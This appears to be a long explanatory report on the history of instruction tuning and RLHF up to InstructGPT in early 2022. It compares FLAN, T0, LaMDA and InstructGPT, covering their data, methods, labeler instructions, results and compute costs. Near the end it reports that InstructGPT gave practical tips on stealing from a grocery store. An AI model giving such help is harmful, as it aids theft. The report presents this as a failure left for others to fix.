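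The disadvantage, as with summaries, is that each answer takes a lot of computing, in this case 64 browsing sessions. Nakano and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped somewhat when computing per answer was limited. Computing per answer matters much more to a company serving paying customers than to a research group testing whether human feedback works.

### What customers of the beta could see

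Customers seldom phrased their requests to GPT-3 as plain instructions, presumably because plain instructions didn't work well. OpenAI therefore had too few such prompts to train a model to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues later explained that labelers wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for API access.

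The instruct models in the January 2021 beta were fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. Customers who tried them in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models, saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on their data. OpenAI later used prompts from these customers to train InstructGPT.

Customers could learn quite a lot by using these models. A plain request was often enough, without the workarounds that GPT-3 had needed, and it was cheaper than a longer prompt with examples because OpenAI charged by the token. Anyone could try the same request on the old and new models and see where the new one still failed. Tingiris's *Exploring GPT-3* (2021), a handbook for developers, describes instruct models built on Davinci and Curie, two of the GPT-3 models on the API. It says that clear instructions can often produce better results with the instruct models than with the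 originals.

The handbook describes the Instruct models but doesn't explain how OpenAI made them. When OpenAI (2021) dropped the API's waiting list in November, it also left this out, describing the Instruct Series only as models that "adhere better to human instructions". By then tens of thousands of developers were using the platform.

This secrecy deterred at least some researchers from using the models. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models make real use of the wording of instructions, but they left out the Instruct Series because they could find no paper or technical documentation for it. They didn't know what tasks OpenAI had trained the models on, so they couldn't tell whether a test task was new to them. OpenAI also released at least two of the models in sequence while they were writing, and they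 had no assurance that an older one would stay available. Their complaint still appears in a 2022 revision of the paper, but it describes the situation before OpenAI published its method.

The early version of OpenAI's instruction-following product was trained on demonstrations alone. Outsiders could easily have assumed that it also used comparisons and reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's papers were about those methods. Even some later instruct models relied on supervised fine-tuning, according to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023). So the beta is evidence, though only in hindsight, that demonstrations alone could make GPT-3 noticeably more useful. Leike did tell Kahn that beta customers much preferred InstructGPT's responses, but he said this in January 2022 and didn't separate the early models from the later ones.

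### How far the evidence reached before 2022

By December 2021, readers of OpenAI's papers had little reason to doubt that human feedback works on a model the size of GPT-3, because the book-summary project and WebGPT had both used it successfully at 175 billion parameters. WebGPT had also extended the method from summaries to long answers on almost any subject. OpenAI released WebGPT's comparisons, and the paper indicated where to spend money by reporting that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 0.4%.

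WebGPT covered many subjects but only one kind of task. About 98% of the comparisons were for questions from the same forum, and labelers always judged answers by roughly the same standard, whether they were relevant, coherent and well supported. That standard doesn't settle how to judge harder cases, such as stories and responses to harmful requests. A book summarizer or a browsing assistant also didn't have to stay good at other tasks, whereas a general model on the API did.

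The instruction-following beta covered a wide mix of requests, but its models were trained without comparisons or reinforcement learning. OpenAI had therefore shown that training on human preferences worked for narrow tasks and that training on demonstrations worked for broad ones, but it had explained only the first method. The obvious next step was to train a single reward model on the full range of customer requests, and nobody had yet published a result from doing so.

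The case for PPO was weaker. The book project supported reinforcement learning over imitation, but WebGPT, which was newer and closer to a general assistant, got its best results without reinforcement learning. A rival lab planning an assistant in December 2021 had good reason to hire labelers and train a reward model, but could sensibly have put off reinforcement learning until best-of-n required too much compute.

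## Instruction tuning without reinforcement learning, 2021 to early 2022

While OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained its instruction-following beta, three other groups published supervised methods for the same purpose. They used existing language research datasets instead of paying people to write demonstrations. They rephrased the datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the result, a method called *instruction tuning*.

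### Turning a dataset into instructions

Most language datasets train or test a single skill. One such skill is natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each example consists of two sentences and a numerical label, which is 0 if the second sentence follows from the first, 1 if it may or may not be true, and 2 if it contradicts the first. An example could look like this:

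- Premise: The wise frog settled a quarrel between two herons.
- Hypothesis: Two herons had been quarreling.
- Label: 0

To convert the dataset, someone writes a template. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) give one for this task in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*: "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" It comes with a list of answers in which 0 stands for "yes", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "no". A program copies the two sentences into the gaps and looks up the answer. The model then trains on the question "If 'The wise frog settled a quarrel between two herons' is true, is it also true that 'Two herons had been quarreling'?" and learns to respond "yes".

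Each converted example pairs a request with a good response, like the demonstrations OpenAI's labelers wrote, but takes far less work to produce because one template converts every example in the dataset. People can also write templates that reverse the task. For example, a set of movie reviews labeled positive or negative can become requests for a positive or negative review, and the model learns to write the review.

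The method can only reuse text that the dataset already contains, though, and in many datasets the answer is a single word.

### Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0

Natural Instructions came first, in April 2021. For *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues collected the instructions that researchers had given to crowdworkers when building nine earlier datasets. These instructions are long, with definitions, warnings, and examples of right and wrong answers. In September, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced Google's FLAN, whose instructions are mostly a single sentence. T0 followed in October from BigScience, an open research collaboration that publicly invited people to write templates and got them from 36 contributors at 24 institutions.

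| | Natural Instructions | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | BART, 140 million parameters | LaMDA before its dialogue training, 137 billion | T5, 11 billion |
| Material | 61 tasks from 9 datasets | 62 datasets of 12 types | 62 datasets of 12 types |
| Held out for testing | 12 tasks in the main test | One type at a time, with a new model for each | Four types, with one model for all |
| Released | Data and code | Code for loading the data | Models, templates and the tool for writing them |

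Holding tasks out matters because a model trained on thousands of inference questions may do well on inference without having learned to follow instructions. To test FLAN on inference, Wei and colleagues removed every inference dataset from its training data, as well as the paraphrase datasets, because paraphrase is a similar skill. The main test of Natural Instructions was easier, since the model had usually seen other tasks from the same broad category.

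FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt, and on 10 of the datasets it beat GPT-3 with examples. These counts use the template that worked best for each dataset on separate development data. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times as large. T0 also seemed less sensitive to prompt wording. The BigScience team tried ten differently worded prompts on GPT-3 for one inference dataset, and GPT-3 did little better than guessing with nine of them.

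The instructions themselves improved performance on new tasks. Wei and colleagues trained the same model on the same examples without instructions, giving it either the bare inputs or just the name of the task and dataset. Both versions did much worse on new types of task than the version trained with instructions. Mishra and colleagues' small model had a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap, of 32 on unseen tasks with full instructions and 13 without any. Adding more training tasks helped only the version that was given instructions.

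Mishra and colleagues also compared their model with GPT-3, using the davinci-instruct engine from OpenAI's instruction-following beta. Their model scored 32 and GPT-3 scored 24, even though GPT-3 was over a thousand times larger. But this lead was mostly due to the prompts, which included examples of wrong answers that apparently lowered GPT-3's score. Without those examples, GPT-3 scored 44 and their model scored 35.

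The groups disagreed about whether instruction tuning works on small models. Wei and colleagues found that it helped at 68 and 137 billion parameters but made models of 8 billion or fewer worse at new tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up all their capacity. The BigScience team saw improvements at 3 billion. They suggested that the difference might come from their more varied templates or from the way T5, the model they tuned, was pretrained. Their result was important for groups without access to a very large model, because T5 was free to download.

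Three groups published versions of instruction following within about six months, which is good evidence that it would have become public without OpenAI. But their tests were narrow. On T0's main tests, the model didn't have to write anything. The researchers listed the possible answers and checked which one the model gave the highest probability. FLAN did generate translations and some other text, but the datasets still had reference answers to compare them with, and nobody had checked whether any of these models could write a decent short story.

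### Handwritten answers and rated chats

OpenAI had also published a supervised method, though for a different purpose. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, wanted GPT-3 to respond better on sensitive topics. They wrote down how the model should behave on eight topics (it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty, for example). They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words. Ten of the questions, including "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, and the other 70 covered general subjects like history and technology.

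After fine-tuning on these 80 answers, GPT-3 models of every size from 125 million to 175 billion parameters gave responses that human raters judged closer to the written positions. The largest models improved the most. On most standard tests, the 175-billion-parameter model stayed within one percentage point of its earlier accuracy.

Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These did less well, which rules out the idea that any well-written text would work equally well. But the passages weren't answers to questions, and the test prompts were all questions, so the control can't separate the effect of the chosen values from the effect of the question-and-answer format. Eighty careful answers on neutral subjects might have produced part of the gain.

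The study showed outsiders that very few handwritten demonstrations could change how a model of GPT-3's full size responds. Solaiman and Dennison told readers to reproduce the results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so a team could try this on GPT-3 without a copy of the model. They didn't share the 70 general questions or their answers. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the method grew out of work for an API customer, and the company was looking for other customers to try it. It was still unclear whether the method would work on real users' prompts. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it cited this study as earlier research in the same direction.

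Google came closer to a reward model. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), published in the same month as OpenAI's announcement, described a chatbot with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the model about any topic, and other crowdworkers rated its responses one at a time. They answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each response made sense, was specific to the conversation, and was interesting. A response counted as sensible if at least three of five raters said yes. Google used several criteria because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" would score 70% on making sense. Separate ratings covered safety.

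Google then trained LaMDA to predict these ratings, so that one model both writes responses and judges them. In a conversation, this works as follows:

1. The model drafts several candidate responses.
2. It estimates how safe each one is, and the system drops those below a threshold.
3. It gives each remaining candidate a quality score, in which making sense counts three times as much as being specific or interesting.
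4. The user sees the candidate with the highest score.

This is best-of-n sampling with a safety filter. Google also used the predicted ratings to choose training data. It scored 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, kept the best 800,000, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Human judgments therefore shaped how the model writes without reinforcement learning.

Google's raters scored each response on its own, while OpenAI's labelers compared responses. People are usually more consistent at comparing, as OpenAI had found with video clips in 2017, and Google partly made up for this by collecting several ratings of each response. One practical advantage of absolute ratings is that a model trained on yes-or-no safety ratings can show whether two responses are both unacceptable. A reward model trained on comparisons can't show this because its scores have no natural zero.

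LaMDA's fine-tuning improved every measure at every model size. Making the pretrained model larger had done little for safety, but fine-tuning improved safety more in larger models. Raters judged 92.3% of the final model's responses sensible. Thoppilan and colleagues also trained it to use a search tool, after which known sources supported 73.2% of the responses that made factual claims. The model still did worse than people with the same tools, and those people were a fairly weak standard because Google hadn't trained them much or paid them for quality.

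Google was collecting human judgments and training a very large model, LaMDA, on them before InstructGPT was public. But LaMDA was designed for conversation, and none of the quality ratings measured whether a response had carried out an instruction.

### The direct test

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the FLAN data, and separately on an extended version of the T0 data, then had labelers compare the resulting models' responses with InstructGPT's. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, with a margin of error of four points for each.

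Both models scored higher than plain GPT-3 in the ratings of overall quality, but only about as high as GPT-3 with a prompt carefully chosen to get it to follow instructions, which requires no training.

These results alone don't show much about the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT differed from the two models in its training data as well as its method. Comparing the two models with OpenAI's own supervised model, which learned only from demonstrations, is a better test of the data. Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the supervised model, but the gap in their figures seems larger. Against the supervised model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%, while InstructGPT won 73.4%.

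The formula that reward models use can turn these percentages into distances on a single scale. InstructGPT is about 1.0 above the supervised model, while the FLAN and T0 models are about 0.9 and 1.0 below it. So replacing public datasets with OpenAI's own demonstrations helped about as much as adding reinforcement learning did. This estimate is rough because adding the distances implies that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN and T0 models 87% and 88% of the time, which is more than it did.

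Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why the public data did poorly. Researchers tend to build datasets for tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while around 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. They also think it is hard for public datasets to match the variety of requests that real users make.

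The first reason seems right, given the conversion method. A model trained on several hundred thousand mostly short answers will probably give a short answer to a request for a story. More data of the same kind wouldn't have fixed this, since the scores from OpenAI's reward model stopped rising after about 400,000 FLAN examples. OpenAI's supervised model, trained on about 13,000 prompts, still did better than a model trained on 896,000 FLAN examples.

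### How far to trust it

OpenAI ran every part of this test, so it could have favored InstructGPT in several ways.

OpenAI's retraining of the two baselines, FLAN and T0, is the least worrying part of the comparison. OpenAI used the same model for both as for InstructGPT, and it was larger than the ones their creators had used. It cut the T0 data from 96 million examples to about a million, but this probably did little harm, since training on the FLAN data had stopped helping well before that point. OpenAI also used its own reward model to pick which version of each baseline to test. This should have helped the baselines, because it selected the versions that OpenAI's labelers were most likely to prefer.

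The labelers are a bigger concern because the team that judged the responses had also written the demonstrations and made the comparisons used to train InstructGPT. The model was therefore trained to suit this group's preferences in particular. OpenAI also hired a second group that had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did. This suggests that the first group's tastes weren't unusual, although both groups came through the same agencies.

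The most important factor is the prompts, which came mainly from people trying out OpenAI's early instruction-following models. The supervised model and InstructGPT had trained on prompts from the same source, though from different customers, whereas these requests were unlike those FLAN and T0 had trained on.

An academic test a few months later gave the opposite result. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded Natural Instructions to 1,616 tasks with help from 88 contributors, and trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on part of the collection. On 119 English tasks that it hadn't seen, this model beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on ROUGE. This time InstructGPT was at a disadvantage, because the other model had trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the same format, and because ROUGE gives a good answer a lower score if its wording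 differs from the reference.

In both tests, the model that had trained on similar prompts won. But the tests aren't equally informative about instruction following in general, because requests from paying customers, even a self-selected group of them, are better evidence of whether a model is useful to the public than tasks that researchers chose because they were easy to grade. The results show that instruction tuning without reinforcement learning didn't work well for these requests with the public data of 2021, but not that it fails in general.

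### Google's larger collection

Google returned to instruction tuning in late 2022 with a much larger collection of 1,836 tasks, which combined FLAN, T0's datasets and Super-NaturalInstructions with new material on reasoning, dialogue and programming. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes had helped by training the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on different versions of the data. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the model scored 41.4% after training on the 2021 FLAN data and 50.3% after training on the new collection. The second score was slightly better than that of OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Google released the collection and the T5 models trained on it, called Flan-T5.

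The new results also weakened the 2021 warning about small models. Performance on unseen tasks kept improving as the number of training tasks rose to 1,836, for all but the smallest T5 model.

One of the improvements came from a detail in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI had trained on a mix of plain instructions and prompts that include worked examples, while most other groups used only one kind. Ouyang and colleagues hadn't tested whether the mix mattered. Longpre and colleagues, at another lab, expected a trade-off but found that mixing the two improved results on both kinds of prompt.

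Longpre and colleagues tested their models on benchmarks with known answers, so Google's larger collection did not settle the argument over customer requests. They do write that instruction tuning alone "shows great promise" for producing open-ended responses that people prefer, citing Google's companion paper on the same models. They call it an open question how far one can get without paying people for demonstrations or ratings. They left out human feedback partly because far less of that data was public. They also mention that training on human feedback had made models worse at many traditional language tasks.

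By January 2022, a team could already build a model without reinforcement learning that tries to carry out requests, including types of task it had never trained on. The team could download T0 or use the published templates to train its own model. Solaiman and Dennison's work had also shown that a few dozen longer answers would noticeably change how a large model responds. The team could not download a broad collection of everyday requests with full-length answers, which OpenAI's supervised model was trained on and the FLAN and T0 models lacked. Collecting one would have taken labelers and a source of realistic requests, but no new algorithm. By December 2021, Anthropic had begun to study whether human comparisons could further improve such a model.

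## What the InstructGPT paper added in early 2022

Unlike the instruction-tuning groups, OpenAI had requests from real users, and labelers to answer them and compare responses. It mostly reused its own earlier method on those requests. Ouyang et al. write that "our methodology follows that of" Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al., who had used it for short continuations and summaries. In the January announcement, OpenAI calls reinforcement learning from human feedback "an existing technique".

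The InstructGPT paper reused a known method, but it added one modest new algorithm, a fair number of engineering details that can spare readers expensive mistakes, and a great deal of evidence that the whole project is worth paying for.

| Component | Earlier OpenAI work | InstructGPT | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the three steps | Tried on summaries in 2019 and 2020 | Same | Inherited |
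| Formula for learning from pairs | Used in 2020 | Same, averaged over each ranking | Inherited |
| KL penalty | Weight of 0.05 in the 2020 summarizer | Weight of 0.02 | Inherited |
| PPO with a separate value function | Used in 2020 | Same | Inherited |
| Close contact with labelers | Used in 2020 | Same, plus a screening test | Inherited |
| What a labeler compares | Two to four responses | Four to nine responses, ranked | Modified |
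| How pairs enter training | As separate examples | All pairs for a prompt together | Modified |
| Size of the reward model | Same as the language model in 2020 | 6 billion parameters for every model | Modified |
| What reinforcement learning maximizes | Reward minus KL penalty | The same plus a pretraining term (PPO-ptx) | New |
| Prompts | Book excerpts, news, Reddit posts, questions | Mixed requests from API users | New |
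| Labeling instructions | Written for single tasks | Written for almost any request | New |

The inherited rows cover most of what makes the method work. OpenAI also kept small conventions from 2020, such as shifting the reward model's scores so that human-written responses average 0 and starting the value function as a copy of the reward model.

OpenAI also managed the labelers much as before, but it added a screening test because customers' requests could touch on sensitive subjects, which Reddit summaries rarely did. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, though it treated these as soft limits.

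### Ranking up to nine responses

A ranking of K responses contains K × (K − 1) / 2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. A labeler can rank nine responses by reading just those nine, whereas judging the 36 pairs one at a time would mean reading 72 responses, counting repeats.

OpenAI collected rankings for 33,207 training prompts. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped ties. The final reward models for the 2020 summarizer were trained on 64,832 comparisons.

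These pairs overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated pairs would. A frog story ranked last of nine loses eight comparisons, all for the same reason. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together and trained on them once, each response could appear in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfit, fitting the responses in its training data at the expense of new ones. OpenAI then put every pair from one prompt into the same update. This way, the reward model processes each of the nine responses only once, which takes much less computing, and Ouyang and colleagues report that it predicted preferences on new data much better.

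InstructGPT changes the 2020 loss formula for pairs only slightly, dividing it by the number of pairs in the ranking so that a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) doesn't count six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs).

The warning about shuffling is more valuable than the longer rankings, which extended a practice from OpenAI's earlier projects. A team that trained on rankings in the obvious way, by shuffling all the comparisons together, would have got a poor reward model and could easily have blamed its labelers.

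### A small reward model for a large language model

In the 2020 work, the reward model, the value function and the language model were all the same size. For InstructGPT, OpenAI built a single 6-billion-parameter reward model and used it to train language models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable, which made it a poor starting point for the value function. PPO would also have required far more compute with two more networks of that size. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong language models.

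PPO needs four networks: the model in training, the frozen supervised model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. If each had 175 billion parameters, the total would be 700 billion. Using a reward model and value function of about 6 billion parameters each reduces the total to about 362 billion.

It was not obvious in advance that a reward model about 29 times smaller than the model it scores would work. It might have missed differences between good responses, or training might have quickly led the larger model to exploit its weaknesses. OpenAI's result showed other labs that they could train a reward model with relatively little compute and use it on their largest language model. The result doesn't show that a small reward model would still be good enough with more comparisons or longer training.

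The appendices contain many smaller findings of this kind:

- A KL weight of about 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results.
- The reward model tolerated changes of up to 50% in its learning rate, but going through the comparisons more than once quickly made it worse.
- Without the pretraining term, PPO runs on the two smaller models broke down whenever the learning rate exceeded a particular value, which the paper gives.
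- For the supervised model, the usual measure of progress began to worsen after one pass through the demonstrations, yet people preferred the model after more passes. OpenAI used 16, and chose the final version by its reward-model score.

An outside team would have needed at least one failed or wasted run to learn each of these findings, though none is a theoretical advance and the last repeats an observation from the book project. At the largest scale, such runs were expensive even for OpenAI, which tried only two learning rates for PPO on the 175-billion-parameter model.

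### PPO-ptx

Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss, caused by training a model to behave as people want, an *alignment tax*. They worried that a large loss would discourage companies from using such training.

Their remedy, *PPO-ptx*, mixes ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning. In the notation of the 2020 formulas, the model now maximizes

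E( r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ) + γ E( log π(z) )

The first part is the familiar reward with its KL penalty, averaged over requests x and the model's responses y. The second part is new. It uses log π(z), which rises as the model gives a higher probability to z, a passage from GPT-3's original training data. The coefficient γ weights this second part. OpenAI used 27.8, and setting γ to 0 gives plain PPO.

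The training program computes one adjustment from a batch of scored responses and another from a batch of pretraining text, then applies both together. OpenAI used eight pretraining passages for every response, which doubled the training time.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO-ptx |
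|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2: answering from a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: reasoning about a passage, often with numbers | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation from French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Plain PPO lost about 21 points on SQuADv2 and 15 on translation. PPO-ptx recovered roughly three quarters of the SQuADv2 loss and two thirds of the translation loss, and it beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It recovered very little on DROP, but the supervised model did almost as badly there, so reinforcement learning can't be the main cause. With worked examples in the prompt, the supervised model matched GPT-3 on DROP and PPO-ptx came within two points. Part of the decline in benchmark scores may therefore come from a change in style, since the DROP score depends on how closely the words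 match a short reference answer, and examples show the model what form the answer should take.

OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was to strengthen the KL penalty. Even with the penalty's weight raised to 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A plausible explanation is that the penalty is calculated only on responses to customers' requests, so it does little to protect skills those requests seldom require. The pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text.

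PPO-ptx, the only new algorithm in the paper, is a small addition. Mixing old data into new training to prevent forgetting was already a familiar idea in machine learning, and OpenAI describes the addition as "a simple algorithmic change". It also made little difference to labelers' preferences, so a team without it could have trained an assistant that people liked about as much. The team would have noticed the gap only on benchmarks or on tasks unlike its training prompts.

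Ouyang and colleagues warn that PPO-ptx may also bring back unwanted behavior found in the pretraining data. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the smallest PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, while the plain PPO models did better than GPT-3 at every size.

### Requests from real users

For InstructGPT, OpenAI mainly used prompts that customers had typed into the Playground. Of the prompts used for the reward model, about 46% asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas, 8% were chats and 7% asked for a rewrite. Summarization, the main subject of the earlier papers, accounted for only 4%.

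To keep a few heavy users from dominating, OpenAI took at most about 200 prompts from each customer and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another. It also removed personal information from the training prompts, and tested the models only on prompts from customers whose data it hadn't used for training. The prompts for reinforcement learning averaged six per customer, which implies roughly 5,000 customers.

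Each step had its own set of prompts:

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labelers | From customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

The usual description of InstructGPT as a model trained on real requests fits supervised fine-tuning less well than the later stages. Customers supplied only 11% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, compared with 80% for the reward model and all of them for reinforcement learning.

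Many of the labelers' 11,295 prompts shared an instruction with other prompts. A labeler wrote one instruction, such as giving the sentiment of a tweet, along with several tweets and their correct labels. A program then turned these into several training examples, using each tweet in turn as the question and the others as worked examples. Demonstrations for labeler-written prompts were often short, with a median of 18 tokens, compared with 39 for customers' prompts.

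For outsiders, these numbers may have been the most useful part of the paper. They showed that the first step needed thousands of demonstrations rather than millions, that labelers could invent most of the prompts for it, and that about 40 people could do the work. The paper also has several pages of sample prompts, which the researchers made up to resemble real ones. They include requests to write a story about a bear who befriends a seal and to rate a text's sarcasm from 1 to 10, and a chat with a bot named Marv that answers reluctantly. A team with no customers could give its labelers this list and ask for more prompts like these, although the result would still be a guess at what its future users wanted.

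### Instructions for judging almost anything

Labelers needed a standard that could cover a story, a tax question and a request for something harmful, so OpenAI told them to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. It took these criteria, with slight changes, from a framework that Anthropic had published in December 2021.

The published excerpt gives examples for each quality. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. A truthful response to a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail points out that she didn't. A harmless response doesn't give bad real-world advice.

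When the qualities conflict, the instructions tell labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in most cases. Labelers should choose the more helpful response only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and doesn't concern a high-stakes subject such as loans, therapy or legal advice. In borderline cases, they should ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help them.

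This excerpt comes from the instructions for the final tests. Labelers had put helpfulness first when labeling the training data. OpenAI therefore tested its models against a standard it hadn't fully trained them to meet, and a team that copied the published instructions would have trained a somewhat more cautious model than InstructGPT.

The labeling instructions changed over the course of the project, and Ouyang and colleagues state in the conference version that they include only excerpts because the full text is very long. OpenAI's GitHub page for the project links to a separate document with the instructions for labeling customers' prompts. OpenAI had already published excerpts from its instructions for labeling summaries in the 2020 paper. But for InstructGPT, it also worked out an answer to a problem it had only warned about in that paper, how to define good behavior on tasks where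 people disagree.

### What the labelers preferred

In the paper's best-known result, labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. The 2020 summarizer had already beaten a supervised model ten times its size, but only on a single task.

The gap was much wider between models of equal size. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 did better when OpenAI put a few worked examples before each request to get it to follow instructions, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). To find those examples, two of the paper's authors each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 in a contest decided by the reward model's scores. A more thorough search might have narrowed the gap a little.

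Most of the test prompts came from people using the early instruction-following models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, such as the first lines of a list or a half-finished story, and got similar results.

On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also more often obeyed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. The results for truthfulness on public tests are weaker. In the preprint, Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the conference version they write only "more often". They thank two outside readers for pointing out that the automatic scoring overstated the gains.

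### How much came from reinforcement learning

The most important result for judging the method is that InstructGPT beat the supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time. This figure probably overstates how much comparisons and reinforcement learning add to demonstrations, for several reasons.

The supervised model's training data included only 1,430 customer requests, while the later steps used tens of thousands. InstructGPT may have won partly because it was trained on more requests like those in the test. A fairer comparison would have used a supervised model trained on demonstrations for the same customer prompts that OpenAI used for its rankings. The supervised model's training data also included many very short answers. In a separate test on toxic language, labelers liked this model's responses least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been writing very short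 or broken text. If labelers tend to prefer fuller answers, some of InstructGPT's gain could come from length. The 2020 paper had estimated the effect of length for summaries, but the InstructGPT paper reports no correction for it.

The two models also differ in their supervised training. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a model trained for two passes through the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The supervised model in the tests was trained for 16 passes, with no pretraining data. The tests therefore compare two final models rather than one model before and after reinforcement learning.

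Ouyang and colleagues also report no test of best-of-n sampling on customers' requests, although it had beaten reinforcement learning in WebGPT three months earlier. They mention simpler alternatives, such as imitating only the best-ranked responses, but leave them for others to try. The paper is therefore strong evidence that people's rankings can improve a general assistant, but much weaker evidence that a team needs PPO to get the benefit.

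### Whether other people would agree

A model trained to please 40 contractors might please nobody else. OpenAI checked this in two ways.

A second group of labelers served as one check. They had not taken the screening test, but they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%.

OpenAI then divided its original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers whose rankings they were trained on, and 69.6% of the fifth group's. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

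Both results suggest that the labelers' idea of a good response was fairly common, but they don't show how widely it was shared. All of these people came through Upwork or Scale AI and worked from OpenAI's instructions. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The labelers also hadn't written the customers' requests, so they could only guess what the customers had wanted.

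The paper reports mistakes that InstructGPT still made. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model accepted the premise about socks because too few training prompts contained false premises, and that it hedged about the pumpkin because they had told labelers to reward humility about what can be known. The model also gave practical tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store, because training had put helpfulness first. This left other labs an obvious problem to work on.

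### What it cost

Ouyang and colleagues give the amount of computing used in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 in total.

| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO-ptx | 60 | 1.6% |

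The two later runs together took 64.9 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.8% of the original training. If a chip sustains 100 trillion calculations per second, the PPO-ptx run would take 600 chip-days, or about $43,000 at $3 per chip-hour. This estimate is rough and leaves out all the experiments before the final run, but it still shows that computing was not the obstacle for a company that already owned a model like GPT-3.

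The cost of labor is harder to estimate. The InstructGPT paper says that collecting the data also cost only a fraction of what OpenAI spent training GPT-3, but it gives neither hourly wages nor a total.

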